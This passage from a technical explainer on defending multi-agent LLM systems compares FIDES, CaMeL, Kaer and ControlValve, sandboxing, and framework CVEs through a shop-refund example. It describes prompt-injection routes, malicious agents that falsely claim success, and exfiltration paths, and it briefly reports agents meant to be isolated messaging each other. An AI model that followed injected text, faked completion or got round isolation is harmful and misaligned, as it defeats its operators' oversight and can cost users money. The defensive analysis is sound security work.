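| Ordinary agent with policy checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
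| FIDES without policy checks | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES with policy checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The policy checks stopped the attacks, even for the ordinary agent. Hiding the text mainly let more legitimate tasks pass those checks. Without the checks, the model could open a variable and follow the instructions in it.

The zeros depend on two choices by the researchers. They labelled a field untrusted if an attack in the benchmark targeted it, whereas a real developer has to guess where attacks will arrive. They also reviewed the successful attacks recorded by AgentDojo and discounted some, including those that changed only the wording of a text. AgentDojo had recorded three successes against FIDES with policy checks. A change of wording could be serious for the shop, because the Reader's summary might falsely report a broken parcel.

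The researchers emphasise that FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than the ordinary agent, but that agent was subject to the same policy checks. Without any checks, an ordinary agent completed about 84% of tasks on average, compared with 50% for FIDES. A better model recovers some of the loss. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, up from 41%.

### A refund under a flow rule

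A flow rule for the shop could let text from an email fill the refund's note but not its destination. Using the integrity labels from FIDES, the rule would be

$$\text{allow} \iff I(\text{call}) = I(\text{order}) = I(\text{account}) = I(\text{amount}) = \text{trusted},$$

where $I(\text{call})$ is the label of the conversation in which the model decided to make the refund. The note does not appear in the rule, so it may come from anywhere. In the cases below, the shop owes €40 for order 4417, and the amount comes from the order record.

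| Order number from | Account from | Refund | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk's request | Order record | To the customer who paid | Allowed |
| Clerk's request | Email | To a fraudster | Refused |
| Clerk's request | Email | To the customer's new account | Refused |
| Clerk's request | Customer's profile, which she updated after logging in | To the customer's new account | Allowed |
| Email | Order record | To whoever paid for that order | Refused |

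In the first case, the email may contain an instruction to send €400 elsewhere, but those words can only end up in the note. In the last case, the account comes from the shop's own records, but the email determined which record the shop looked up, so the result inherits the email's label.

In the third case, the rule blocks a legitimate request. The customer has closed her old bank account and emails the shop her new account number. The rule treats her number the same as the fraudster's because both came from an email. A better model would not help, because the rule does not depend on how the model classifies the email.

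In many of the banking tasks that FIDES failed, the user asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, for example to schedule a payment. These tasks require the agent to act on instructions in a document, which is the same behaviour that injections exploit.

The shop can handle the new account in other ways. The customer can log in and enter the number herself, or a clerk can phone her to confirm it. If she already had two verified accounts on file, the quarantined model could choose between them, because a choice from a fixed list cannot introduce a fraudster's account. Each option has its own weakness; for example, a fraudster with her password could enter a different account on the website.

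If the decision to refund also depends on the email, the call becomes untrusted. The shop could then accept a yes-or-no answer to the question "does the customer report damage?" This would keep the money out of a stranger's account, but a customer who lies about the damage would still get her refund. The note also remains untrusted after the refund, and an agent that reads old notes next month could follow an injection in one of them.

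### Keeping the labels when agents talk

CaMeL and FIDES track labels within one agent. In the attack on the job-applicant system, every agent ran CaMeL, but the orchestrator sent text from a database in a message to the notification agent, which treated it as a trusted request.

Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that this weakness affects any system in which one agent calls another and at least one tool returns untrusted data. An agent can call that tool and put the result into its next message to the other agent, whose plan then depends on untrusted data. The proof assumes that some user request leads to this sequence, which seems realistic, since passing on results is the main reason to have several agents.

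Their solution, multi-CaMeL, divides every request to another agent into a message and a set of variables. In the shop, the Planner's program might contain:

```python
payments_agent(
    message="Refund the given order and attach the given note.",
    variables={"order": 4417, "note": note},
)
```

The interpreter rejects the request if the message depends on any tool result. The Payments agent's planning model reads the message but not the contents of the variables, and the variables keep their tags.

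In MultiAgentDojo, when CaMeL protected each agent separately, attacks still succeeded 0.5% of the time with GPT-4.1 and 0.4% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Every successful attack crossed from one agent's data into another's instructions. With multi-CaMeL, no attack succeeded against any of the five models. The agents ran without policies on the tags, so the tests show how well the designs prevent new actions, but not how well they protect the values used in planned actions.

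CaMeL itself caused most of the drop in completed tasks. On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks for groups of agents, it reduced completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Keeping the labels between agents reduced completion by another 3.2 points on average, and by another 0.85 points for the two strongest models.

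Most failures occurred because the program could not add a step after an unexpected result. In other cases, an agent could not find data for the requested machine or dates, so it returned data for similar ones, and the program continued without catching the error. The planning model must also know the format of every tool's results in advance. The researchers added a description of this format to every tool, and a developer would need to do the same once for each new tool.

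Multi-CaMeL covers systems in which each agent receives requests from only one other agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues leave group chats, shared memory and message queues to future work, so their guarantee does not extend to AutoGen's group chat.

### Fixing the order of agents

A system can also limit which agents act and in what order. AG2 Classic's table of permitted speakers and a fixed graph in LangGraph are simple versions of this. ControlValve (Jha and colleagues, 2025) creates the limits for each task. According to *Kaer* (Mallick, Rose and colleagues, 2026), ControlValve first derives a grammar that defines the permitted sequences of agents, then adds rules, written by a language model, about what each agent may be told to do. The grammar and rules are ready before execution starts, so an attacker's text cannot influence them.

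The grammar would give the shop little protection, because a fraudulent refund can follow the same path as a legitimate one, from the Reader to the Planner to the Payments agent. The shop would have to rely on the rules about instructions to catch it.

Mallick and colleagues compared ControlValve with Magentic-One, which has no such defence, and with their own system, Kaer. Their benchmark has 14 tasks, each with an obstacle that becomes apparent only during the work, such as a broken document reader. In the attack trials, the file-reading agent was malicious and pursued one of 14 goals, such as running a script or making the system skip a step. They ran each system and model through 820 attack trials and 70 harmless ones. Each entry below gives the share of attacks blocked, then the share of harmless trials completed.

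| System | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magentic-One | 35.0% / 91.4% | 47.8% / 78.6% | 50.1% / 84.3% |
| ControlValve, grammar only | 42.2% / 75.7% | 59.1% / 68.6% | 60.2% / 55.7% |
| ControlValve, grammar and rules | 69.8% / 54.3% | 80.4% / 34.3% | 78.7% / 54.3% |
| Kaer | 92.3% / 64.3% | 88.0% / 65.7% | 79.9% / 41.4% |

Across the three models, the grammar alone blocked only 7 to 11 percentage points more attacks than Magentic-One, and the rules blocked another 19 to 28 points. The benchmark puts ControlValve at a disadvantage because every task requires something that a plan made in advance is likely to miss. Refunds in the shop follow much the same steps every time, so fixed limits would probably block less legitimate work there.

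### Replanning after a blocked action

When a control blocks a step, the system needs another way to finish the task. If the blocked agent can explain the problem in its own words, an attacker can use the explanation to influence the new plan, much as a false error message does. Kaer restricts what the agent can report:

1. A subtask fails because a gateway refuses a tool call, a tool breaks or the agent gives up. The gateway or the agent reports one or more of 13 fixed failure conditions, such as "endpoint access denied" or "information not found".
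2. The planner receives these conditions, the task and the current plan, but no text from any agent.
3. It proposes a repair from seven permitted operations, which include running a step again, giving it to another agent and inserting a new step. It cannot change completed steps.
4. Ordinary code checks that the new plan uses only permitted tools and sends each agent's output only to permitted recipients. Any additional permission requires the user's consent, and the number of repairs is limited.

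If the shop's flow rule refused a refund to an account number taken from an email, the Planner would receive only the message that the refund service had denied access, not the agent's suggestion to "use the new account below". It could then add a step that asks the customer to log in and update her details.

The fixed conditions help block attacks. When Mallick and colleagues let agents report failures to Kaer's planner in free text, the share of blocked attacks fell from 92.3% to 75.7% with GPT-5.6 Sol. Completion rose from 64.3% to 74.3%, because the planner could now receive details such as which web page contained the missing data.

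Kaer does not filter the output of successful steps, so a malicious agent can report success and hide an instruction in its result, which the next agent may follow. A malicious agent can also do nothing and claim to have finished. This false claim worked in 34% of trials with GPT-5.6 Sol but never against Magentic-One, whose orchestrator reads every reply.

The researchers therefore added a model that checks each result and either accepts it or rejects it with one of the fixed conditions. In trials where the malicious agent always claimed success, the share of blocked attacks rose from about 87% to 96.8% with both GPT-5.6 models. An attacker may fool this check, but the system is then no less secure than it was without the check, because the check cannot pass free text to the planner.

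The results also suggest that better models will reduce only some of the task failures these defences cause. CaMeL and FIDES lost fewer tasks with stronger models, which are better at writing programs and handling variables. But Kaer solved the same eight tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol as with GPT-5.6 Terra, while the other systems completed more with Sol. Most of the tasks Kaer failed needed information that its fixed conditions withhold from the planner. A better model cannot recover that information, nor can it get the customer's emailed account number past the flow rule.

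### What frameworks include, and what they would need

FIDES has come closest of these restrictions to ordinary use. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced its release in Microsoft Agent Framework that May. According to Microsoft, FIDES runs as middleware, labels every piece of content, carries the labels through tool calls and applies policies before a sensitive tool runs. The shop would still have to decide which sources to trust and which tools are sensitive.

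| Defence | Where it runs | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Delimiters and source tags | In the model's input | The developer can add them in any framework |
| Training to rank instructions | In the model | Depends on the model |
| Filters and guardrails | In front of the agent or alongside it | The OpenAI Agents SDK has a place for them; DataFilter and PromptArmor come from research |
| FIDES | In middleware around the agent loop | Microsoft Agent Framework |
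| CaMeL and multi-CaMeL | In an interpreter that runs the agent's program | Research code |
| Fixed order of agents | In the framework's routing | AG2 Classic and LangGraph, if the developer defines it |
| ControlValve and Kaer | In the orchestrator; Kaer also uses a gateway | Research systems |

Microsoft claims that most agents in production rely on a defensive prompt or a handwritten list of permitted actions. A list check like ScopeGate's is deterministic, since it gives the same answer every time, though Microsoft claims that neither defence is. But such a list does not record where a value came from, which labels do.

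In a group of agents, labels would have to stay attached to the data through every message. AutoGen's source field is not enough, because it names only the last writer. When the Reader summarises an email, the summary must keep the email's label, even if the Reader's model adds a claim that the content is verified. Each value also needs its own label. If the whole message shared one label, a single sentence from the email would make the trusted order number next to it unusable.

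Group chat is especially difficult because the framework sends the Reader's summary to every agent. Under FIDES's rule, all their later decisions would be untrusted, and the shop's flow rule would refuse every refund. To avoid this, the framework could send the other agents a reference to the summary and keep the text out of their input until one of them needs it. Shared memory would have to store each entry's label with it, or an agent could read an injection a week later without its label. Microsoft's description of FIDES mentions tool calls, so a team with several agents should test whether labels also stay attached through handoffs and broadcasts.

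The framework would also need a controlled way to raise a label, such as having a clerk confirm the new account number. Only ordinary code should be able to change the label, and it should record who confirmed what. If another organization's agent sends data labelled as trusted, the shop should treat the data as untrusted until it has checked it against its own records, because the label is only that organization's claim.

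## Which protections come from the platform rather than the framework?

The operating system, the network and the cloud account can limit the harm from a hijacked agent because their rules apply whatever the model writes. For example, they can block the agent's program from opening a customer database or sending data over the internet. But someone has to configure these limits, and flaws in a framework's own code can undermine them. The limits also cannot distinguish a legitimate refund from a fraudulent one.

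So far, the shop's agents have only called fixed tools. Suppose the shop adds an Analyst, an agent that writes short Python programs and runs them on a spreadsheet of past refunds to look for patterns. The spreadsheet includes customer comments, so an attacker can plant an injection in one. If the injection works, the Analyst runs the attacker's program, and the harm depends mostly on where that program runs.

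### Processes, containers and virtual machines

An ordinary process gives the least protection. The operating system keeps each program's memory separate, but a program normally has all the permissions of the user who started it. According to Microsoft's *autogen_ext.code_executors.local* documentation, AutoGen's local executor saves each block of code to a file and runs it as a separate process in a working directory. The code can still open any file outside that directory that the user can open. The documentation carries a "Danger" label and advises caution with code from a language model.

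A container gives a program its own file system and view of the network. The program cannot open the host's files unless someone shares a folder with it. All containers on a machine use the same kernel, the core of the operating system, so a flaw in the kernel could let a program escape. A virtual machine has its own kernel and is harder to escape from, but it takes more memory and starts more slowly.

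A container around the whole application protects the rest of the machine, but not the agents from one another. If the Reader and the Payments agent are objects in one Python process, code running in that process can read the Payments agent's keys from memory. To separate them, the shop has to give each agent its own process and account, as it would for separate SPIFFE identities. For the Analyst, it also makes sense to run the model-written code in a separate container from the agent that requested it.

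### Where frameworks run model-written code

AutoGen offers this second arrangement. According to Microsoft's *Command Line Code Executors*, its Docker executor creates a container and runs all commands inside it, by default with a small standard Python image. (Docker is the most common container software.)

A developer can also let AutoGen choose the executor. Microsoft's *Source code for autogen_ext.code_executors* shows that the function for this checks whether Docker responds and, if so, tries to create the Docker executor. If Docker is missing or the executor fails to initialize, the function issues a warning and returns the local executor. A fault in Docker could therefore cause an application that normally runs the Analyst's code in a container to run it directly on the server, and the warning may end up in a log that nobody reads. A developer who names the Docker executor explicitly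 avoids this fallback.

CERT Coordination Center's public warning, *CrewAI contains multiple vulnerabilities including SSRF, RCE and local file read* (2026), describes a similar fallback in CrewAI. CrewAI's code tool normally used Docker, but when it could not reach Docker, it ran the code in a restricted Python environment on the host. That environment blocked a list of modules, but the list omitted one that lets Python call C functions. Code that used this module could escape the restrictions, so an injection that reached an agent with the tool could give an attacker control of the machine.

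CrewAI replied that its documentation described the fallback and that the tool checked for Docker before every execution. But the check gave no protection, because when it failed, the tool ran the code in the weaker environment. On 20 May 2026, CrewAI said it had removed the tool, deprecated the setting that allowed code execution, and now advised developers to use external sandboxes. A CrewAI developer who wants an agent to run code therefore has to choose a platform to run it on.

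| Framework | Where model-written code runs | If the container is unavailable |
|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, automatic choice | In a container if Docker responds | On the host, with a warning |
| CrewAI, before the tool's removal | In a container | In a weak Python sandbox on the host |
| CrewAI, after the tool's removal | In an external sandbox that the developer supplies | Depends on the developer's code |
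| AG2 | On the host or in a container, as the developer chooses | Depends on the developer's code |
| LangChain and LangGraph | Wherever the developer runs it | No mandatory sandbox |
| OpenClaw | In a sandbox, if the developer configures one | Depends on the configuration |

The entries for LangChain, LangGraph and OpenClaw are based on Lazer and colleagues' comparison. A December 2024 version of AG2's *Code Executors* describes local execution as suitable for development and testing but not ideal for production.

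The fallbacks are convenient for trying out a framework on a laptop without Docker, but in production it is safer for the code not to run at all than to run on the host. If the Analyst's code refuses to run, the shop goes without a report for a day, whereas code that runs on the host by accident could expose every customer's data.

### One injected command in three places

Suppose a comment in the spreadsheet makes the Analyst run a program that searches every file it can open for passwords and customer data, then sends what it finds to the attacker's server.

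| | Developer's laptop, no container | Container with network access | Container without network access |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's documents, source code and saved keys | Exposed | Protected, unless someone shared them with the container | Protected, unless someone shared them with the container |
| The refund spreadsheet | Exposed | Exposed | Readable by the program, which cannot send it out directly |
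| Keys that the developer placed in the container | Does not apply | Exposed | Readable by the program, which cannot send them out directly |
| Other machines on the company's network | Reachable | Often reachable | Out of reach |
| Accuracy of the Analyst's report | At risk | At risk | At risk |

On the laptop, the program could also set itself to restart after every reboot. Running it in a container that the shop deletes after each task prevents this. But the container doesn't protect the spreadsheet, because the Analyst needs it in the container to do its job. The shop can reduce what could be stolen by removing names and account numbers before copying the data into the container.

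Cutting off the network closes only the direct route. The program can print the customer data, and the framework will add that output to the Analyst's history as an ordinary result. If the Analyst passes the result to an agent that can send email, the data may leave the shop that way. Let $\mathrm{Net}(P)$ be the set of outside addresses that a program or agent $P$ can contact itself, and $\mathrm{Next}(P)$ the set of programs and agents that receive its output. The places where its data could end up are then

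$$\mathrm{Out}(P) = \mathrm{Net}(P) \cup \bigcup_{Q \in \mathrm{Next}(P)} \mathrm{Out}(Q).$$

For the injected program, $\mathrm{Net}(P)$ is empty, but $\mathrm{Out}(P)$ may still include every email address. The shop can shrink $\mathrm{Out}(P)$ by accepting only a fixed form of output from the container, such as a table of monthly totals, and using ordinary code to check the output before any agent receives it.

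### File permissions and separate accounts

When a program opens a file, the operating system checks the file's permissions against the program's account. In the redirected-link experiment, the agents read a private file because an earlier check was out of date. If that file had belonged to another account, the operating system would have refused to open it.

The same protection limits the damage from mistakes in a framework's tools. The CERT Coordination Center also warned that CrewAI's tool for loading JSON files (a common data format) did not validate the path, so an attacker could use it to read other files on the server. CrewAI has since added path checks to its tools, along with a setting that turns them off. If the tool runs under an account that can open only one folder, an attacker gains little from the old flaw or from the checks being turned off.

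Accounts with outside services work similarly. The Reader's mail account needs permission to read the inbox but not to send or delete messages. The refund service needs a payment key, but no agent has to hold it. Each agent should have its own cloud account, because a shared one has the same drawbacks as a shared access token.

### Outbound network rules

An outbound rule lists the addresses that a program may contact and blocks all others. The Reader, for example, needs only the mail server, the model provider and the Planner, so its rule can list just those three. The rule should run outside the Reader's container, on the host or in a proxy, where code inside the container cannot change it.

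The list also has to cover internal addresses. The CERT Coordination Center reports that CrewAI's search tools did not properly validate the web addresses they received, so an attacker could make the server fetch content from internal and cloud services. This attack, called server-side request forgery, is particularly dangerous in the cloud, where many machines can request credentials from an internal "metadata" address. CrewAI says that its tools now block private and metadata addresses, but a network rule also covers tools that the shop writes itself.

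Injected code can still send data out through an allowed address. If the Analyst's container may download files from a storage service, the code may be able to upload the spreadsheet to the attacker's account at the same service, because a rule based on addresses treats both accounts alike. It is safer to copy the necessary files into the container beforehand and block all connections.

Teams also have to test isolation. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents meant to work in isolation had exchanged messages on a shared board during a cyber evaluation. A team should run code inside the container that tries to reach the internet, the other agents and any shared storage, and repeat the test whenever the configuration changes.

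### Keys that the agent's process never receives

Many programs keep their keys in environment variables, named values that the operating system gives a process when it starts. Any code in the process can normally read them. A secret store encrypts keys, restricts which accounts may fetch them and can replace them regularly. But if the store only copies the payment key into the Payments agent's environment variables, an attacker who runs code in that agent's process can still read it.

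The shop gets more protection by keeping the payment key in a separate refund service. The Payments agent sends that service a request with a narrow, short-lived token, and the service looks up the order, adds the key and contacts the payment provider. An attacker who takes over the agent's process can request refunds while the takeover lasts, but cannot steal the payment key and use it elsewhere.

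### Framework code that weakens the platform

A framework runs with the application's permissions, so a flaw in its code can expose whatever the platform allows the application to read. Researchers found several such flaws in LangChain, LangGraph and AutoGen Studio between late 2025 and mid-2026.

A flaw in LangChain could expose the values of environment variables. LangChain can save its objects as text and rebuild them later, and a reserved marker shows which parts of the text are objects. According to GitHub's *LangChain serialization injection vulnerability enables secret extraction in dumps/loads APIs* (2025), the functions that saved data did not escape ordinary data containing this marker, so LangChain treated an attacker's text as one of its own objects when it reloaded the data. One type of object stood for a secret, and by default LangChain replaced it with the value of an environment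 variable that the attacker could name.

A prompt injection could trigger this without any tool call by influencing certain extra fields in the model's response, which LangChain saved and reloaded during ordinary work such as streaming events to a log. The advisory lists twelve affected uses. Cyata (2025), the security company whose researcher reported the flaw, found that an attacker could obtain a key without seeing any of the model's answers. LangChain could rebuild an object that contacts a web address as soon as it is created, and the attacker could choose the address and put the key in the request. Cyata suspected that the flaw could also lead directly to code execution, but had not confirmed it.

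An outbound network rule would have blocked the request to the attacker's server, and a key stored in a separate service would not have been among the environment variables. The fix escapes the marker and stops LangChain from loading secrets from the environment unless a developer enables that behavior.

LangGraph's flaws were in its checkpoints, the saved states from which a workflow can resume. Porat (2026), in *From SQLi to RCE*, combined two of them:

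1. An application let users search the history of a conversation with a filter of their own. LangGraph put the filter's field names directly into a database query, so an attacker could add commands to the query. This is known as SQL injection.
2. The altered query returned an extra row with a false checkpoint. The row did not exist in the database.
3. LangGraph rebuilt the checkpoint's contents with code that could call any Python function named in them, including one that runs commands on the server.

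This attack can succeed even when the language model works as intended, and no defence against prompt injection would affect it. It works only if the team hosts LangGraph itself, stores the checkpoints in SQLite (a simple database) and lets users control the filter. Porat found the same kind of injection in the version for Redis, another database.

The maintainers' advisory, GitHub's *LangGraph checkpoint loading has unsafe msgpack deserialization* (2026), rates the third step as only moderate in severity. According to the advisory, an attacker must be able to change the stored checkpoints, and the maintainers know of no practical way to exploit the flaw in existing deployments. Porat's false row shows that write access was not always necessary. But the fix for the SQLite query had been available for almost three months when the advisory appeared in March 2026, so the maintainers' assessment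 is fair for applications that had installed it.

After installing the March update, a developer still has to turn on strict mode to block unapproved types. By default, according to the advisory, LangGraph still rebuilds these types and only logs a warning. Until strict mode is on, anyone who can write to the checkpoint store may be able to run code with the application's permissions, so the shop should protect the store as carefully as the application itself.

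AutoGen Studio, a graphical interface for building AutoGen prototypes, had a flaw that Microsoft (2026) named AutoJack. If a developer ran the Studio on the same laptop as a web-browsing agent and the agent opened an attacker's page, a script on that page could connect to the Studio service that starts tool servers. The service accepted connections that appeared to come from the same machine, required no login even when the developer had turned logins on, and ran whatever program the request named. In Microsoft's demonstration, asking an agent to summarise a web page opened the calculator on the developer's desktop.

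Microsoft attributes the first of these failures to the agent's browser running on the same machine. That explanation seems incomplete, because a browser normally reports the address of the page a script came from, not the address of the machine the browser runs on. Either a proper login check or running the agent in a separate container that could not reach the Studio would have stopped the connection.

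Sources also disagree about who was exposed. Microsoft states that the flawed service never appeared in a release on PyPI, the public index from which developers install Python packages, but The Hacker News (2026) downloaded two pre-releases from PyPI and found the service in both. Microsoft's statement is correct for the stable release, version 0.4.2.2, which developers got if they installed AutoGen Studio in the usual way. In June 2026, when the article was published, both pre-releases were still available, and the fix existed only in the source code on GitHub. Microsoft reported no attacks outside its own research.

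| Flaw | Affected versions | What the attacker needs | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain: secrets from reloaded data (CVE-2025-68664) | langchain-core before 0.3.81, and from 1.0.0 until 1.2.5 | Influence over data that LangChain saves and reloads | 0.3.81 or 1.2.5 |
| LangGraph: SQLite query (CVE-2025-67644) | langgraph-checkpoint-sqlite before 3.0.1 | Control of the filter in a history search | 3.0.1 |
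| LangGraph: Redis query (CVE-2026-27022) | langgraph-checkpoint-redis before 1.0.2 | Control of the filter in a history search | 1.0.2 |
| LangGraph: loading of checkpoints (CVE-2026-28277) | langgraph before 1.0.10 | Control of a checkpoint's contents | 1.0.10, with strict mode turned on |
| AutoGen Studio: AutoJack | Pre-releases 0.4.3.dev1 and 0.4.3.dev2, and some builds from GitHub | A browsing agent on the same machine that opens the attacker's page | GitHub source from commit b047730 onwards |

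Updating removes only known flaws, while platform limits also help against undiscovered ones. Microsoft therefore recommends running AutoGen Studio under a low-privilege account or in a container, even for developers whose version never had this flaw.

### Managed platforms for agents

Cloud companies also sell services that run agents or control their access. Amazon has Bedrock AgentCore, and Google has its own agent platform. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID extends the company's identity system to agents. According to Microsoft, it gives agents their own identities, with rules for access and governance, so that they do not inherit a developer's privileges. Microsoft's Conditional Access can block access in real time when it receives signals that an agent or device is risky.

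Microsoft's claim that Entra Agent ID would reduce the damage from attacks such as AutoJack is only partly convincing. In AutoJack, the Studio started the attacker's program under the account of the developer running the Studio, so the program could use any keys that account could open. A separate identity for the browsing agent would help only if the Studio also ran without the developer's privileges.

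Some platform protections apply without any changes to the framework code. If the shop moves its program to a host that isolates each customer's workload and restricts outbound connections, the program gains both protections. LangGraph provides a small example. Porat notes that LangChain's own hosting service stores checkpoints in PostgreSQL and was not vulnerable to the attack, while the same workflow could be vulnerable on a team's own server with SQLite.

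Other protections require the developer to reorganize the program. For example, to give the three agents separate identities, the shop still has to run them as separate processes and register each one. Likewise, a managed gateway can check only the tool calls that pass through it. If the Payments agent's tool contacts the payment provider directly, the gateway's policy does not apply to those calls, even after the agent moves to a managed platform. The shop would have to send the calls through the gateway and block the direct route with a network rule.

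Monitoring services have similar gaps. Microsoft's Prompt Shields scans the text a model receives for injections. In AutoJack, it might have caught an injection that sent the agent to the attacker's page, but not the script that ran once the page was open. Defender for Cloud raises alerts about models hosted on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, so a team using another provider's models would not get those alerts. Security software on the laptop might detect the Studio starting an unexpected program.

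### What the platform does not know

The strongest argument against relying on the platform is that it lacks the facts needed for most refund decisions. Its records do not identify which agent in a process requested a refund, which task the request was for, or whose text prompted it. Suppose the Payments agent sends two refunds of €40, one for a broken parcel and one because of a prompt injection. The payment provider receives two requests from a legitimate client with a valid key, and they differ only in the account and the reference.

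A platform can identify an agent by its separate account and the agent's task by an attenuated token. To determine where a piece of text came from, the platform would have to rely on labels kept by the application, at which point most of the decision has moved into application code.

The platform's controls work best as a limit on the worst case. If the payment provider caps the shop's refunds at €1,000 a day and somebody reviews the payments every three days, a complete takeover of all the agents costs the shop at most about €3,000 in refunds before anyone looks. This limit holds even for injections that no one has thought of yet. However, an attacker who uses up the day's €1,000 also blocks honest customers' refunds until the next day.

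The table below shows what each layer can contribute to the shop's security. Entries under "framework" describe what the library does or offers, and entries under "application" are work for the shop's own developers.

| Property | Model | Framework | Application | Platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying who sent a message | Infers it from the text | Records the last writer, reliably only within one process | Checks the recorded name in code | Authenticates processes with keys and certificates |
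| Limiting which tools an agent can use | May decline to use a tool | Runs only the tools assigned to the agent | Assigns the tools | Withholds the accounts and keys that other tools need |
| Checking a refund's amount and destination | May notice an odd value | Usually checks types; offers hooks and approvals | Compares the request with the order record | Caps the total |
| Narrowing permissions when agents delegate | No | Not by default | Requests or creates a narrower token | Issues and verifies tokens |
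| Preventing injected text from causing an action | Often resists, without a guarantee | Label tracking in Microsoft Agent Framework, if a developer configures it | Decides which sources may determine which values | Detects some injections; limits the resulting damage |
| Detecting another agent's false report | Sometimes | No | Requires independent evidence | Shows only who sent the report |
| Confining model-written code | No | May offer a container, sometimes with an unsafe fallback | Refuses to run code without the container | Enforces the container, virtual machine and file permissions |
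| Stopping data from leaving | May refuse to send it | Not by default | Limits what each agent reads and which tools can send data | Blocks connections that are not on the list |
| Protecting keys | No | Can expose them through flaws | Keeps them out of agents' processes and messages | Stores them and restricts who can fetch them |
| Tracing and stopping a compromised agent | No | Supplies names and message history | Records which text led to which call | Records requests and disables accounts |
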